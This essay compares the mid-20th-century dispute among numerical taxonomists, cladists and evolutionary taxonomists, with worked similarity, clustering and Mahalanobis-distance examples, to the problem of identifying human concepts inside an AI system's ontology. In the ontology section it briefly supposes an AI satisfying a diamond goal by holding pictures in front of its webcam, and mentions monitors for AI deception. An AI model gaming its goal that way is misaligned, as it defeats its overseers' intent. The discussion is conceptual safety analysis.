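# What the Biological Taxonomy Dispute Teaches About Natural Categories and Matching Concepts with AI

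## The dispute over classification and the question it raises for AI

Taxonomy is the part of biology that sorts organisms into named groups. From the late 1950s into the 1980s, taxonomists disagreed, often bitterly, about whether to base those groups on how closely organisms resemble one another or on which of them share an ancestor. People who now look for human concepts inside artificial intelligence systems face a related problem, because they too need to know whether a category reflects the world or the choices of whoever defined it.

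A dolphin and a trout both have a streamlined body, fins and a tail that drives them through water. A dolphin and a cow both breathe air, keep a high and steady body temperature and suckle their young, and they share a more recent common ancestor with each other than either does with the trout. Biologists group the dolphin with the cow, but why is that grouping better? Perhaps the two have more features in common once their internal anatomy is counted, or perhaps only ancestry matters. A fisheries inspector might say that the question has no answer until somebody explains what the grouping is for.

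Classifying animals by counting their similarities plausibly gives the same result for dolphins as classifying them by ancestry, but the two methods give different results for crocodiles. A crocodile looks much more like a lizard than like a sparrow, yet crocodiles share a more recent ancestor with birds than with lizards.

A *taxon* (plural *taxa*) is a named group of organisms, such as a species or a family. A *character* is a feature on which taxonomists compare organisms, and its possible values are its *states*. For the character "body covering", the states might be scales, feathers and hair. Choosing characters takes judgement. The textbook *Cladistics* points out that beetles and birds both have wings, but that a bird's wing consists of bones, muscles, blood vessels and feathers, while a beetle has two sets of membranous wings, the front pair hardened and useless for flying. A taxonomist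 comparing the two animals could record a similarity by writing "wings: present" for both, or a difference by writing "feathers" for the bird and "hardened forewings" for the beetle.

A *clade* is an ancestor and all its descendants. Mammals form a clade, but the traditional group of reptiles does not, because it leaves out birds, which descend from the same ancestor as crocodiles and lizards. Fish don't form a clade either, because any common ancestor of all fishes is also an ancestor of cows, dolphins and people. A biologist who accepts only clades must either give up "fish" as the name of a taxon or classify these mammals as fish.

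### Three schools

Evolutionary taxonomy was the established view when the dispute began. Its best-known advocates, the zoologist Ernst Mayr and the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson, wanted a classification to reflect both the branching of lineages and how far each lineage had changed since it branched. Birds could therefore keep their own class because they had changed a great deal, even though crocodiles are their closest living relatives. Specialists used their experience, rather than a formula, to balance branching against change. *Well-Structured Biology* (Sterner, 2014), a history of the numerical school, summarises Simpson's account of the work as eight steps, from selecting specimens to choosing names. Simpson added that taxonomists follow these steps with a good deal of "overlapping, jumping, and backtracking". He also called taxonomy a "useful art", which *The Future of Phylogenetic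 Systematics* (Williams, Schmitt and Wheeler, 2016) contrasts with the science that later taxonomists believed they had made of it.

Numerical taxonomy, or phenetics, was the school of Robert Sokal, a biologist with strong statistical training, and Peter Sneath, a bacteriologist. Its followers scored organisms on many characters, weighted every character equally, computed an overall similarity for each pair and used an algorithm to group similar organisms. They did not consider evolutionary history until the groups were complete. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, a short memoir of the work, Sneath (1986) described its aim as "objective groupings".

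Cladistics began with Willi Hennig, a German entomologist who worked on flies. Cladists accept only clades as taxa, and they identify a clade by looking for shared derived characters, which are features that arose in the common ancestor of a group and distinguish the group from its relatives. Milk production is one such character for mammals. Not every similarity counts as evidence for a clade. Dolphins and cows also share a backbone, but so do trout, so a backbone doesn't help show which two of the three are most closely related.

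*Two kinds of natural classification and hybrid classifications*, an essay on the philosophy of taxonomy, distinguishes grouping by shared causes from grouping by shared appearance. Although evolutionary taxonomists and cladists both talk about ancestry, the essay puts Mayr, an evolutionary taxonomist, with the numerical school, or pheneticists, because he and they both wanted to group organisms by their apparent similarities. They differed over which similarities to measure. Mayr thought that theory should guide the choice and that the pheneticists were not justified in leaving it out.

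### From 1950 to 1981

Hennig published his theoretical book in German in 1950, but it had little effect on English-speaking taxonomists for another fifteen years, during which the numerical school appeared.

It began in three independent groups, with five researchers by Sterner's count, whose founding papers all came out between June 1957 and July 1958. At Oxford, G. A. Harrison was trying to interpret the Mount Carmel skulls and found that anthropologists had no defensible way of choosing the measurements that mattered for evolution. Harrison and A. J. Cain, who studied land snails and had few fossils to go on, arrived at the idea of weighting all characters equally, provided that no character followed necessarily from another. Sneath had sorted 38 strains of the bacterium *Chromobacterium* into two broad groups and wanted to know whether these were two species, but the literature on classification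 offered very little logic for deciding. Sneath recalled deciding on a London bus that attributes should have equal weights, because some seem more important only through their correlations with the others.

Sokal bet his fellow entomologists at the University of Kansas over lunch that mathematics could classify organisms better than they could. They were traditional taxonomists with little taste for mathematics. Charles Michener, the department's authority on bees, supplied data on 122 characters of 98 species. The computed groups slightly improved on Michener's own, and the two published together. Sterner notes that Michener helped evaluate the results, so testing the method still relied on the expert judgment it was meant to do without. Sterner also notes that the pair took a couple of years to realize they had measured resemblance rather than reconstructed evolutionary history.

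Sokal and Sneath published the school's manifesto, *Principles of Numerical Taxonomy*, in 1963. For a while, the school seemed to be the only revolution in taxonomy. Williams and colleagues describe a 1964 volume, *Phenetic and Phylogenetic Classification*, that never mentioned cladistics, even though its introduction declared that taxonomy was on the verge of a great upheaval.

Hennig published a short summary of his ideas in English in 1965, and a full translation, *Phylogenetic Systematics*, followed in 1966. It argued that the system of descent should serve as the general reference system for all of biology. Mayr and Simpson were among those openly hostile to it. According to Williams and colleagues, some of its eventual audience came to it indirectly, through a 500-page monograph on midges by the Swedish entomologist Lars Brundin, whose opening pages explained Hennig's ideas so clearly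 that a group of fossil-fish specialists in Stockholm and London adopted them. In December 1966, Sokal presented the rival programme to the general public in *Numerical Taxonomy*, an article for Scientific American. According to its standfirst, computers could now handle large numbers of characteristics in classifying living organisms, fossils and "even imaginary organisms".

Sneath and Sokal's second book, *Numerical Taxonomy*, followed in 1973. It was a new work rather than a revision, and discussed in detail matters such as homology (likeness inherited from a common ancestor) that, by Sneath's account, the two had glossed over ten years earlier. It also covered numerical methods for reconstructing lines of descent, so by then computation was no longer exclusive to one side. Hennig's followers founded a society in his name in 1980. The competing schools were still quarrelling when Mayr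 surveyed them in 1981.

### Finding our concepts inside an AI system

An *ontology* is the set of things and categories that a mind or model uses to describe the world. People use several. For example, a chemist who thinks in terms of atoms at work still thinks in terms of tables and chairs at home. An AI system trained to predict the world will also have an ontology, in the sense that its internal states track some features of the world and ignore others. Even if the system predicts well, those features may not be the ones people have words for.

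This matters when people want to direct or check the system. Suppose they instruct it not to harm human beings, or build a monitor to raise an alarm when it plans to deceive someone. For the instruction or monitor to act on the system's own model of the world, something in that model has to correspond to "human being" or "deceive". If the correspondence is only rough, the system may follow the instruction in every case anyone has tried and depart from it in others.

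Ontology identification is the task of finding what in an AI system's ontology, if anything, corresponds to a concept people use. The standard example, from the LessWrong article *Ontology identification*, is an imaginary AI whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Diamond looks like an easy case because its amount is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, and no delicate human values are involved.

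The article first considers giving the goal to AIXI, a theoretical agent with far more computing power than any real machine. AIXI considers every computer program that might be generating its sensory input and gives most weight to simple programs that have predicted the input well. A programmer can interpret such a program's output, because it has to match the stream of bits from AIXI's webcam. The best program may well contain a model of the world that is accurate down to the atom, but there is no general rule for finding the number of diamonds from the program's inner workings. Another version of *Ontology identification* describes the programmer's problem as finding the carbon atoms among the ones and zeroes. The programmer also cannot define the goal by what the webcam records, because the agent could then satisfy it by holding pictures of diamonds in front of the lens.

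Programmers could fix an AI's ontology beforehand, but this can fail if the real universe doesn't fit that ontology. Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not nuclei, and build an AI that can only represent universes made of indivisible atoms. Its code defines carbon as object type 6, and diamond as any place where a type 6 object is bonded to exactly four others of type 6. This makes diamond easy for the programmers to find. But the real universe has nuclei and quantum fields, and the AI will encounter evidence of them. Since it can't represent them directly, its simplest remaining explanation is that an enormous computer made of indivisible atoms is simulating nuclear physics and feeding the results to its webcam. The AI would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the imaginary world around that computer, and its actual behavior would be unpredictable.

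A sensible agent would conclude that carbon had been nuclei with six protons all along, and carry on. *Ontology identification* gives no formula for reaching that conclusion and lists finding one as an open problem. The problem can also arise without new physics. An AI that finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds has also changed its ontology, and according to the article, this will probably happen much earlier.

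*Concept matching* is the broader activity of pairing concepts across two minds, models or classifications and saying how well each pair fits. In the diamond example, the pair is the programmers' "carbon atom" and the later "nucleus with six protons". The fit is very good but not perfect, since the newer ontology distinguishes carbon-12 from carbon-14, which has two more neutrons and forms the same kinds of bonds. The match leaves open whether a diamond made of carbon-14 is a diamond, because the question never arose under the older concept. The article compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, once people have stopped treating minds as indivisible and begun to see them as assemblies of abilities. The answer to that question depends partly on what people care about, so comparing the two ontologies can't settle it.

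The term "ontology identification" is used in different ways. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a University of Tartu thesis, defines it as the problem of connecting a system's goals to different ontologies so that the goals have the same effect when the ontology changes. The thesis argues that the name covers many problems of unequal difficulty, including a family that concerns changes in how fine-grained the model is. Finding the counterpart of a human concept is a narrower task, but carrying a goal safely from one ontology to the next seems hard without it.

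The taxonomists' dispute is relevant to a hope raised in the LessWrong article. If an AI had to state its hypotheses in a rich language of objects, causes and categories, the hypothesis that predicted best might already contain diamond as a natural category, meaning one that reflects structure in the world, and programmers could look it up in a list. Taxonomists spent decades pursuing a version of that hope. The numerical school wanted to compute sound groups from the data and took unusual care to keep everything else out. It accepted any character that was not logically redundant, counted all characters equally, and based each stage of the work only on the output of the stage before. Sterner reads this as an attempt to turn classification into what Herbert Simon called a well-structured problem, one with definite moves and a definite test for a solution. Simon developed the idea while studying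 which problems artificial intelligence could handle. Sokal and Sneath's 1963 book described numerical taxonomy as equally applicable to "concepts and entities other than organisms".

Their critics examined the procedure in print for the next twenty years, often arguing about the same organisms, which left a long public record of where human choices entered a method designed to exclude them. The parallel with AI has an obvious weakness, because organisms have a genealogy whether or not anyone classifies them, and it is much less clear what could play that role for the concepts inside an AI system.

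## How numerical taxonomy turned measurements into groups

A numerical taxonomist recorded specimens' characters in a table, used it to make a table of similarities, and turned the similarities into a tree diagram. Each stage used only the output of the one before, so anyone who disliked the tree had to start again with other specimens, characters or algorithms.

### The table of characters

Numerical taxonomists first had to decide what to classify, which could be individual animals, strains of a bacterium, species or whole genera. Sokal and Sneath called all of these operational taxonomic units, which let them use one procedure at every rank and, as Sterner points out, avoid the dispute over what a species is. Simpson's list of steps had included sorting specimens into populations and species before comparing them. Sokal and Sneath left that step out, but often somebody still had to do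 it. Michener's bees, for example, entered the calculation as 98 species, so a bee specialist had already decided which bees belonged to the same species.

The next step was to choose characters. Sokal and Sneath wanted unit characters, meaning those that taxonomists could not logically divide further within the study at hand. "Large yellow flowers", for example, would become one character for size and another for colour. What counts as a unit depends on the instruments available, since a microscope may reveal several differences where a hand lens shows one. Mayr reported that numerical taxonomists preferred well over a hundred characters. Sokal and Sneath conceded that only specialists in a group of organisms could define and describe its characters.

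The taxonomist then coded the states as numbers. A character that an organism either has or lacks becomes 1 or 0, while a length or weight can stay as it is until the taxonomist considers scale. An absent character is different from missing information. A taxonomist who sees that a beetle has no wings can record a 0, but if only the head of a fossil survives, nobody knows whether the animal had wings. The statistician Gower (1971), in *A General Coefficient of Similarity and Some of Its Properties*, handled missing information by leaving out the affected comparisons and averaging over the remaining characters.

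### A number for every pair

The simplest measure of similarity is the proportion of characters on which two organisms match. Let *a* be the number of characters scored 1 in both organisms, *d* the number scored 0 in both, and *b* and *c* the numbers scored 1 in only one or only the other. With *n* characters in all, the simple matching coefficient is

S = (a + d) / n

Cormack (1971), in *A Review of Classification*, credits this coefficient to Sokal and Michener. The following example applies it to three imaginary taxa with ten two-state characters.

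| Taxon | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A and B agree only on characters 1 to 6, so their similarity is 0.6. B and C agree only on characters 7, 8 and 9, which gives 0.3. A and C agree only on character 10, which gives 0.1. On this measure, A and B are the closest pair.

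That result depends on counting shared zeros. If 0 means that a feature is absent, A and B are similar only because of what they both lack, and any two organisms lack countless things. The Jaccard coefficient, a / (a + b + c), which Gower says Sneath used in his 1957 work on bacteria, ignores shared absences. It gives A and B a similarity of 0 and B and C a similarity of 2/9, so which pair in the table is most alike depends on which founder's coefficient is used. Gower thought there was no general answer to whether shared absences should count. If the states are black and white, a match on either should count, but two organisms that are both "not black" may have little in common. Absence can also be informative, because some genes suppress a feature.

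Measurements call for a distance instead. If every character is an axis in space, every organism is a point, and Pythagoras's theorem gives the Euclidean distance between organisms *i* and *j*:

d(i, j) = √[ Σₖ (xᵢₖ − xⱼₖ)² ]

Here xᵢₖ is the value of character *k* in organism *i*, and the sum runs over the characters. Gower (1969), in *A survey of numerical methods useful in taxonomy*, gives an example with two specimens. They are 10 and 12 mm long, 1.5 and 1.3 mm broad, and 3 and 4 mm high, and they weigh 21 and 24 grams. The squared differences are 4, 0.04, 1 and 9, which add up to 14.04, so the distance is about 3.75. Recording only the length in centimetres would reduce the squared distance to 10.08 without any change in the specimens. Taxonomists therefore usually divided each measurement by its standard deviation or its range in the sample, a choice that Gower considered arbitrary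 and that could affect the groups.

The two measures agree for two-state characters. Each mismatch adds 1 to the squared distance, so d² = n(1 − S). The distances in the example are 2 for A and B, about 2.65 for B and C, and 3 for A and C.

Michener's 98 species make 4,753 pairs. Sokal had no computer for comparing them, so he worked with tabulating machines and mechanical calculators, according to a 2024 memoir for the National Academy of Sciences by Rohlf, who became Sokal's student in 1958, and Futuyma.

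### From similarities to a tree

Clustering begins with every unit in a group of its own. The algorithm joins the two most similar groups, works out how similar the new group is to each of the others, and repeats this until only one group remains. In average linkage, a method that goes back to Sokal and Michener's 1958 paper, the similarity between groups U and V is the mean over all pairs with one member in each:

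S(U, V) = [ Σ s(i, j) ] / (|U| × |V|)

The sum covers every *i* in U and every *j* in V, and |U| is the number of members in U. In the example, A and B join first, at a similarity of 0.6. The similarity between their group and C is the mean of 0.1 and 0.3, so C joins at 0.2. The taxonomist draws the result as a dendrogram, a tree diagram in which the height of each fork shows the similarity at which two branches joined.

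Another rule, single linkage, uses only the most similar pair between two groups, so C would join at 0.3. It can also produce long chains whose ends have little in common. Gower compared seven fruits on eight characters, such as whether they were hard or had segments. Grapefruit matched both lemon and orange on seven characters, while lemon and orange matched each other on six. Single linkage joins all three at 7/8. Average linkage first joins one of the tied pairs, chosen arbitrarily, then adds the remaining fruit at 13/16. Both trees separate the citrus fruits from the apples, pears, plums and greengages, and Gower expected methods to agree whenever the groups were distinct. He expected them to differ over borderline cases, which were also the ones taxonomists argued about.

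The taxonomist gets groups from the tree by drawing a line across it at some level of similarity. A line at 0.5 leaves A and B together and C alone. One proposal was to give the levels fixed meanings, so that branches joining below 0.5 might be different genera and those joining between 0.5 and 0.8 different species. Gower called this fallacious, because adding characters that all the organisms share raises every similarity. If A, B and C also agree on ten more characters, A and B join at 0.8 and C joins them at 0.6. C changes from a separate genus to a separate species, although the tree keeps the same shape.

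The clustering algorithm will produce a tree from any table of measurements, so a tree is not evidence that the data contained any groups. Gower reported that clustering randomly assigned characters had given results comparable to those from some real data.

### Why leave out experts and ancestry?

The lunchtime bet in Kansas was about experts' authority to decide which features mattered most in classification. As Rohlf and Futuyma tell it, an expert on a group of insects would assert that some features, such as the form of the genitalia, were better guides than others, such as wing length. An outsider had no way to check this. In 1957, Michener and Sokal made the modest claim that the new method could "remove some of the subjective bias from taxonomy".

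The school also accused evolutionary taxonomists of circular reasoning. Suppose a taxonomist guesses that two beetle species are close relatives because they have similar jaws, puts them in one genus, and then cites the genus as evidence that the jaws evolved only once. The original guess already assumed that the jaws evolved only once. The school meant to avoid this circularity by leaving evolution until last.

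Hennig had already answered a similar charge of circularity. He thought biologists could move back and forth between a proposed genealogy and the evidence for it, using each to correct the other, and he quoted an ethnographer's remark that the charge applies "logically, but not to practical investigation". His reply is fair when there is separate evidence to check the genealogy against, such as where the organisms live. It was less useful to Sneath, whose field had little more than unjustified guesses about the ancestry of bacteria.

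Sneath needed a definition of a good group that did not depend on ancestry, and he found one in conversation with the botanist J. S. L. Gilmour. In a 1940 essay, Gilmour had applied to taxonomy the ideas of logical positivism, a philosophy that ties meaningful statements to observation. He held that people classify living things in order to make generalizations about them. In this sense, a natural classification draws on all the attributes of the organisms and so serves many purposes, while an artificial one uses few attributes and serves few purposes. Sokal and Sneath made this a matter of degree: a classification is "more natural the more propositions there are" to be made about its classes. For example, someone who learns that an animal is a mammal can infer that it has hair, a backbone and a four-chambered heart, and that the females produce milk, but someone who learns only that it is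 white can infer almost nothing else about it.

This definition doesn't depend on descent, and it applies equally well to minerals or books. Sterner describes the notion of purpose underlying it as somewhat vague, and says that Sokal and Sneath's reasons for thinking many equally weighted characters would give the most natural groups relied more on intuition than their statistics did. They also had no obvious way to count propositions, since one statement about an animal's heart can easily be split into four.

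### The case for equal weights

Part of the case for equal weighting was that nobody could justify any other weights in advance. Gower argued that a taxonomist given organisms unrelated to any known group has no grounds for favouring one character over another. Some characters are better than others for telling the groups apart, but taxonomists can see which only once the groups exist.

Sokal and Sneath also used genetics to argue for their method. They wanted to compare genomes, but in 1963 they could rarely observe genes directly, so they treated visible characters as a sample of the genome. Their *nexus hypothesis* was that more than one gene is likely to affect each character and that most genes affect more than one character. Their *nonspecificity hypothesis* was that no large class of genes affects only one kind of character, such as behaviour, or only one region of the body, such as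 the head. If both are true, there is no special reason to choose one character over another to represent the genome, and any large and varied set should do.

This gave them their main hope, the *matches asymptote hypothesis*: the similarity between two organisms should settle towards a stable value as a taxonomist adds characters. They estimated that even a hundred characters would probably reflect no more than 15 per cent of the genome. This did not worry them because they needed only the proportion of matches, which they could estimate from a small sample, just as a pollster can estimate a party's share of the vote from a small fraction of the voters.

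If the characters really were a random sample, the standard error of a similarity S based on n characters would be √[S(1 − S)/n]. The similarity of 0.6 between A and B, based on ten characters, would have a standard error of about 0.15. With a hundred characters, the standard error would fall to about 0.05.

However, taxonomists scored what they could see and what their colleagues had found useful rather than a random sample of characters, and many of those characters varied together. There is also a deeper difficulty, which is that averages over different kinds of characters may not agree. An average over more and more skull measurements will usually settle, whatever the organisms are like, but the arithmetic doesn't guarantee that an average over more and more enzymes will settle at the same value. Sokal and Sneath needed the nonspecificity hypothesis to guarantee that, and the hypothesis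 is a claim about how organisms develop that could be false.

The hope of stability is closely connected to Gilmour's idea of naturalness. Cormack observed that if a classification hardly changes when somebody measures new characters on the same organisms, it must already have predicted something about those characters, which is possible only if they are correlated with the old ones. A stable classification therefore supports statements about features nobody has examined yet, which is most of what Gilmour wanted from a natural one.

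### What "objective" meant

Sneath wrote in 1957 that, in theory, the best classification of a body of data would be whatever a calculating machine produced from it. Numerical taxonomists called a method "objective" if its steps were explicit and other people could repeat them. *The normative structure of mathematization in systematic biology* (Sterner and Lidgard, 2014) describes the ideal as a calculation that anyone could repeat exactly, even if they knew nothing about the organisms. In 1942, Mayr had also tried to make taxonomic method explicit, but his rules relied on human judgement. A taxonomist had to interpret the pattern of two populations' geographical distribution to decide whether they were species or subspecies.

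Cormack cites a more demanding definition from 1964, under which a classification is objective if independent workers reach similar conclusions. The school's procedure guaranteed agreement only among people who started with the same table and used the same coefficient and clustering rule. Two people who each examined the specimens and drew up their own table might still get different trees. Gower told a symposium of mite specialists in 1967 that they would still need their own judgement at nearly every stage.

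Numerical taxonomists also used the experts' classifications to test their techniques. Cormack complained that most new work tested techniques on organisms that already had a standard classification, and that when a technique failed, its author modified the technique and never questioned the standard. One technique placed 12 per cent of the specimens correctly at first, 60 per cent after a modification, and nearly 80 per cent after its authors added features that deliberately copied the subjective methods behind the established groups.

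Even so, the explicit steps let critics test a tree in a new way. They could change one character, scale or clustering rule, rerun the calculation and see which groups changed.

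## Why the groups changed with characters, weights and coordinates

A numerical taxonomist's groups could change with the choice of characters, weights, units and variables, or rules for distance and clustering. The numerical school had a reply to each problem, and several were good, but none removed the need to make these choices.

### Four sets of characters from one group of bees

Charles Michener, who had supplied the bees for Sokal's bet, later described another group of bees that posed a problem for the method. His *Discordant evolution and the classification of allodapine bees* (1977) covers the allodapines, which live mainly in Africa. Most bee larvae grow up in separate cells, but allodapine larvae share a burrow. They have evolved various structures for holding themselves in place, handling food and, apparently, sensing one another. Michener thought these larvae more varied in form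 than all other bee larvae put together. Most of the adults, however, are "monotonously similar". The main exceptions are social parasites, which live in the nests of related species and take the place of the egg-laying female. The adult parasites look very different from their hosts, but their larvae look much like the hosts' larvae.

Two allodapine species can therefore be very different as larvae and nearly alike as adults, or the other way round. Michener gathered every known variable that was easy to code, 269 in all, and divided them into four sets covering the larvae, the pupae, the outside of the adults and the male genitalia. He wrote that if each set were used to classify the species by overall similarity, the four classifications "would be exceedingly different".

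The stable similarity that Sokal and Sneath hoped to reach by adding characters may therefore have one value for larvae and another for adults. Suppose two species match on 90 per cent of their larval characters and 30 per cent of their adult ones. A table with 100 larval and 50 adult characters gives them a similarity of 0.7, while a table with 50 larval and 100 adult ones gives 0.5. Adding more characters in the same proportions makes each figure steadier but doesn't bring the two closer.

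The school responded by using as many kinds of character as possible. This avoids the problem of relying on wings alone, but it doesn't determine how many characters should come from the larva. There is no full list of a bee's characters to sample from, as a pollster can sample voters from an electoral register. Michener expected biochemistry and internal anatomy to bring further disagreements, so that a classification by similarity would always be open to change when a new set of characters became available.

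Using every character would cause a different problem. Southern Illinois University's *Zoology 510, Class Notes for Ridley, Chapter 14* point out that the distinction between natural and artificial groups would then lose its meaning. People usually call a group natural if its members share features beyond those that defined it, and a classification that already used every character would presumably leave none to test this.

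A numerical taxonomist could also answer that the two classifications differ because bee larvae resemble one another in a different pattern than adult bees do. Someone who studies life in the burrow might want the larval classification. This seems right to me, but it means giving up the single general-purpose classification that numerical taxonomists had promised.

Michener expected a hypothesis about how lineages branched to be more stable than a measure of similarity, but he thought a classification based only on branching would group very different bees together or separate very similar ones.

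### Equal weights are weights

A general formula for similarity lets each character *k* have a weight wₖ:

S = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ

Here sₖ is 1 if two organisms match on character *k* and 0 if they don't. Setting every wₖ to 1 gives the simple matching coefficient. Equal weights are still a choice, and their effect depends on how finely someone has divided the organism into characters.

The imaginary taxa A and B matched on six characters out of ten, while B and C matched on only three, numbers 7, 8 and 9. Suppose the taxa are insects, character 7 is long legs and character 8 is long antennae. A second taxonomist scores three segments of the leg and three parts of the antenna separately, and finds that the parts of each are always long or short together. Of the 14 characters now in the table, A and B still match on six, which gives 0.43, but B and C match on seven, which gives 0.5, so B now joins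 C first. Neither taxonomist gave any character extra weight, but the second one's table counts leg length and antenna length three times each.

The school's rule against logically redundant characters doesn't prevent this, because a long thigh does not logically imply a long shin. A stricter rule against any character that varied closely with another would discard much of the evidence for birds, because feathers, beaks and wishbones go together across the animal kingdom and the taxonomist could keep only one of them. Cormack warned that most of the correlation in a table probably comes from the clusters the taxonomist is looking for.

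The taxonomist therefore wants to discount leg segments that lengthen together because one growth process controls them, but keep features that occur together because the animals belong to the same group. Both kinds of correlation can produce the same columns of ones and zeros. To tell them apart, the taxonomist needs to know something about how the animals develop or, as the cladists argued, about their ancestry.

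Flowers raised a similar problem. Petals may be white, red or striped, but a flower without petals has no petal colour. Anyone comparing flowers therefore has to decide how much having petals should count relative to the details of the petals. Cormack reports that Kendrick and Proctor wanted to weight the presence of such a feature by one more than the number of characters that depended on it. With three dependent characters, presence would count four times as much as each of them. Williams preferred to reduce the weight of a mismatch on each dependent character to a third. Others recorded "no comparison" for the flower without petals and left the dependent characters out. Each of these methods is reasonable, but they can give different similarities for the same flowers.

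Ignorance of the organisms was the best argument for equal weights, but it doesn't determine what should be weighted equally. With Michener's bees, a taxonomist could give equal weight to each of the 269 variables or to each of the four sets. A larger set would have more influence under the first scheme.

### Metres, centimetres and the tails of mice

Measurements have a further problem, because their units act as weights. Take three animals:

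| Animal | Length | Mass | Distance from P, using metres | Distance from P, using centimetres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.0 m | 10 kg | – | – |
| Q | 1.5 m | 10 kg | 0.5 | 50 |
| R | 1.0 m | 11 kg | 1 | 1 |

A taxonomist who uses metres finds that P is nearest to Q and groups them together, while one who uses centimetres for the same animals finds that P is nearest to R and groups those two instead. A grouping has this fault, called coordinate dependence, when it changes because someone describes the same facts in different units or variables.

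The usual scaling, which divides each measurement by its range or standard deviation, cancels the units. If we divide by the range, Q and R are both at a distance of 1 from P, whether we measure length in metres or centimetres. But the result depends on which other animals are in the sample. If a fourth animal is 1 m long and weighs 20 kg, the range of masses grows from 1 kg to 10 kg, and R becomes P's nearest neighbour. If the fourth animal is instead 3 m long and weighs 10 kg, Q is the nearest.

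Cormack had two other objections to routine scaling. One variable may vary more than another for biological reasons, and scaling removes that difference along with the units. Scaling should also be based on the variation within each cluster, but taxonomists used the variation across the whole sample because they had not yet found the clusters.

Standardising also fails when somebody changes the variables rather than the units. Suppose one zoologist measures the body length and tail length of three mice, and another measures their total length and tail length. Each can work out the other's figures by adding or subtracting the tail length.

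| Mouse | Body (cm) | Tail (cm) | Total (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Y | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Z | 13 | 7 | 20 |

Both zoologists divide each variable by its range, which is 3 cm for the body, 5 cm for the tail and 4 cm for the total. The first zoologist uses body and tail, finds that X is 0.78 from Y and 1.17 from Z, and groups X with Y. The second uses total and tail, finds that X is 1.08 from Y and 0.6 from Z, and groups X with Z. Dividing by the standard deviation instead produces the same disagreement. People who study neural networks face a version of this problem, since they can also mix a network's variables without losing information.

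*The Cluster Structure of Thingspace*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, represents each object as a point in a space with a dimension for every characteristic, including mass, volume and density. Any two of those three determine the third. This redundancy is harmless for describing an object, but a distance that adds up differences along all three dimensions counts some of the same facts twice. The essay maps the world's birds into this space using a distance that fits human judgements of similarity as closely as possible. Yudkowsky regards the resulting clusters as structure in the world, which people observe before they form the category "bird". That may well be true of birds, but the map can't be evidence that the clusters are independent of people's judgements, because its distances are fitted to those judgements.

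### How far Mahalanobis distance helps

Statisticians already had a distance that gives both mouse zoologists the same answer. Mahalanobis distance measures a difference against the variation that is usual in that direction. Write **x** and **y** for the lists of measurements of two organisms, and **S** for the covariance matrix, a table of how much each variable varies and how much each pair varies together. Then

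D² = (**x** − **y**)ᵀ **S**⁻¹ (**x** − **y**)

With two variables, this becomes

D² = (u² − 2ruv + v²) / (1 − r²)

where *u* and *v* are the differences in standard deviations and *r* is the correlation. Suppose that leg length and wing length have a correlation of 0.9. Two insects that differ by one standard deviation in both, with the same insect larger each time, have a D² of about 1.05. If one has the longer legs and the other the longer wings, D² is 20. Ordinary squared distance on the standardised variables is 2 in both cases. Mahalanobis distance treats the first difference as hardly more than one difference in size, which also deals with much of the trouble over splitting characters.

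It survives any invertible linear change of variables, meaning any rescaling or mixing from which the old variables can be recovered. Let the matrix **A** carry out the change. The difference **x** − **y** becomes **A**(**x** − **y**), and the covariance becomes **ASA**ᵀ. The new squared distance is

(**x** − **y**)ᵀ**A**ᵀ (**ASA**ᵀ)⁻¹ **A**(**x** − **y**) = (**x** − **y**)ᵀ **S**⁻¹ (**x** − **y**)

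because every **A** cancels. Changing metres to centimetres is a linear change, and so is replacing body length with total length.

Nonlinear changes of coordinates can still alter the groups. If three disc-shaped fossils are 1, 5 and 8 mm across, the middle one is closer in diameter to the largest. But their areas are in the proportions 1, 25 and 64, so it is closer in area to the smallest. Mahalanobis distance doesn't remove this disagreement, because with a single variable it only divides every difference by the same number.

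The larger difficulty is where to get **S**. Cormack recommended using the variation within populations when a taxonomist has several specimens of each. This works well for comparing known species whose variation is similar enough to pool. But somebody has to sort the specimens into species first, and a bacteriologist with one record for each strain has no such variation to measure. Using the covariance within the groups that the analysis is meant to discover would be circular.

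Computing **S** from the whole sample instead can hide the groups. Suppose a large sample contains equal numbers of two beetle species, whose averages differ by 10 mm in body length and 10 mm in leg length. Within each species, the two lengths vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 mm. The species averages are about 14 units apart when **S** is computed within species, but only about 2 units apart when it is computed from the whole sample, because most of the variation in the sample comes from the gap between the species. With the whole-sample **S**, two beetles of the same species would also be about 2 units apart if one had a body 1.4 mm longer and legs 1.4 mm shorter than the other.

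In small samples, the whole-sample Mahalanobis distance can be the same for every pair of organisms. This happens when there is exactly one more organism than there are variables and **S** has an inverse. With two variables, for example, the three organisms form a triangle, and some invertible linear change makes it equilateral. The change doesn't affect Mahalanobis distances, and the symmetry of an equilateral triangle makes all three equal. The same argument works for *p* variables and *p* + 1 organisms, using the higher-dimensional counterpart of an equilateral triangle. With the usual formula for covariance, the common distance is √(2p).

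P, Q and R are therefore all exactly 2 units apart, and so are the three mice. The two zoologists now agree, but only because they can no longer use the method to tell which mice are most alike. This was a practical problem for a school that liked to use a hundred characters or more. Michener's original table had 122 characters and fewer than 100 species, which is too few species for **S** to have an inverse.

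In 1970, F. James Rohlf proposed avoiding the circularity by forming clusters in sequence and using a cluster's local geometry to measure distances from organisms already in it. Cormack noted that this removes the problems of both scale and correlation, because linear changes do not affect it. However, the distance from one organism to another may differ from the distance in the other direction. A cluster also needs several members before it has a covariance, so another rule must start the process.

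### Distances and clustering rules

Even with agreed characters, weights and units, taxonomists had to choose a formula for distance. Suppose one beetle differs from a second by 3 mm in length and 3 mm in breadth, and from a third by 5 mm in length alone. The Euclidean distances are 4.2 and 5, so the second beetle is closer. Adding the differences gives 6 and 5, so the third is closer. Euclidean distance gives more influence to a single large difference, and taxonomists can't use geometry to decide whether it should, because that is a question about beetles.

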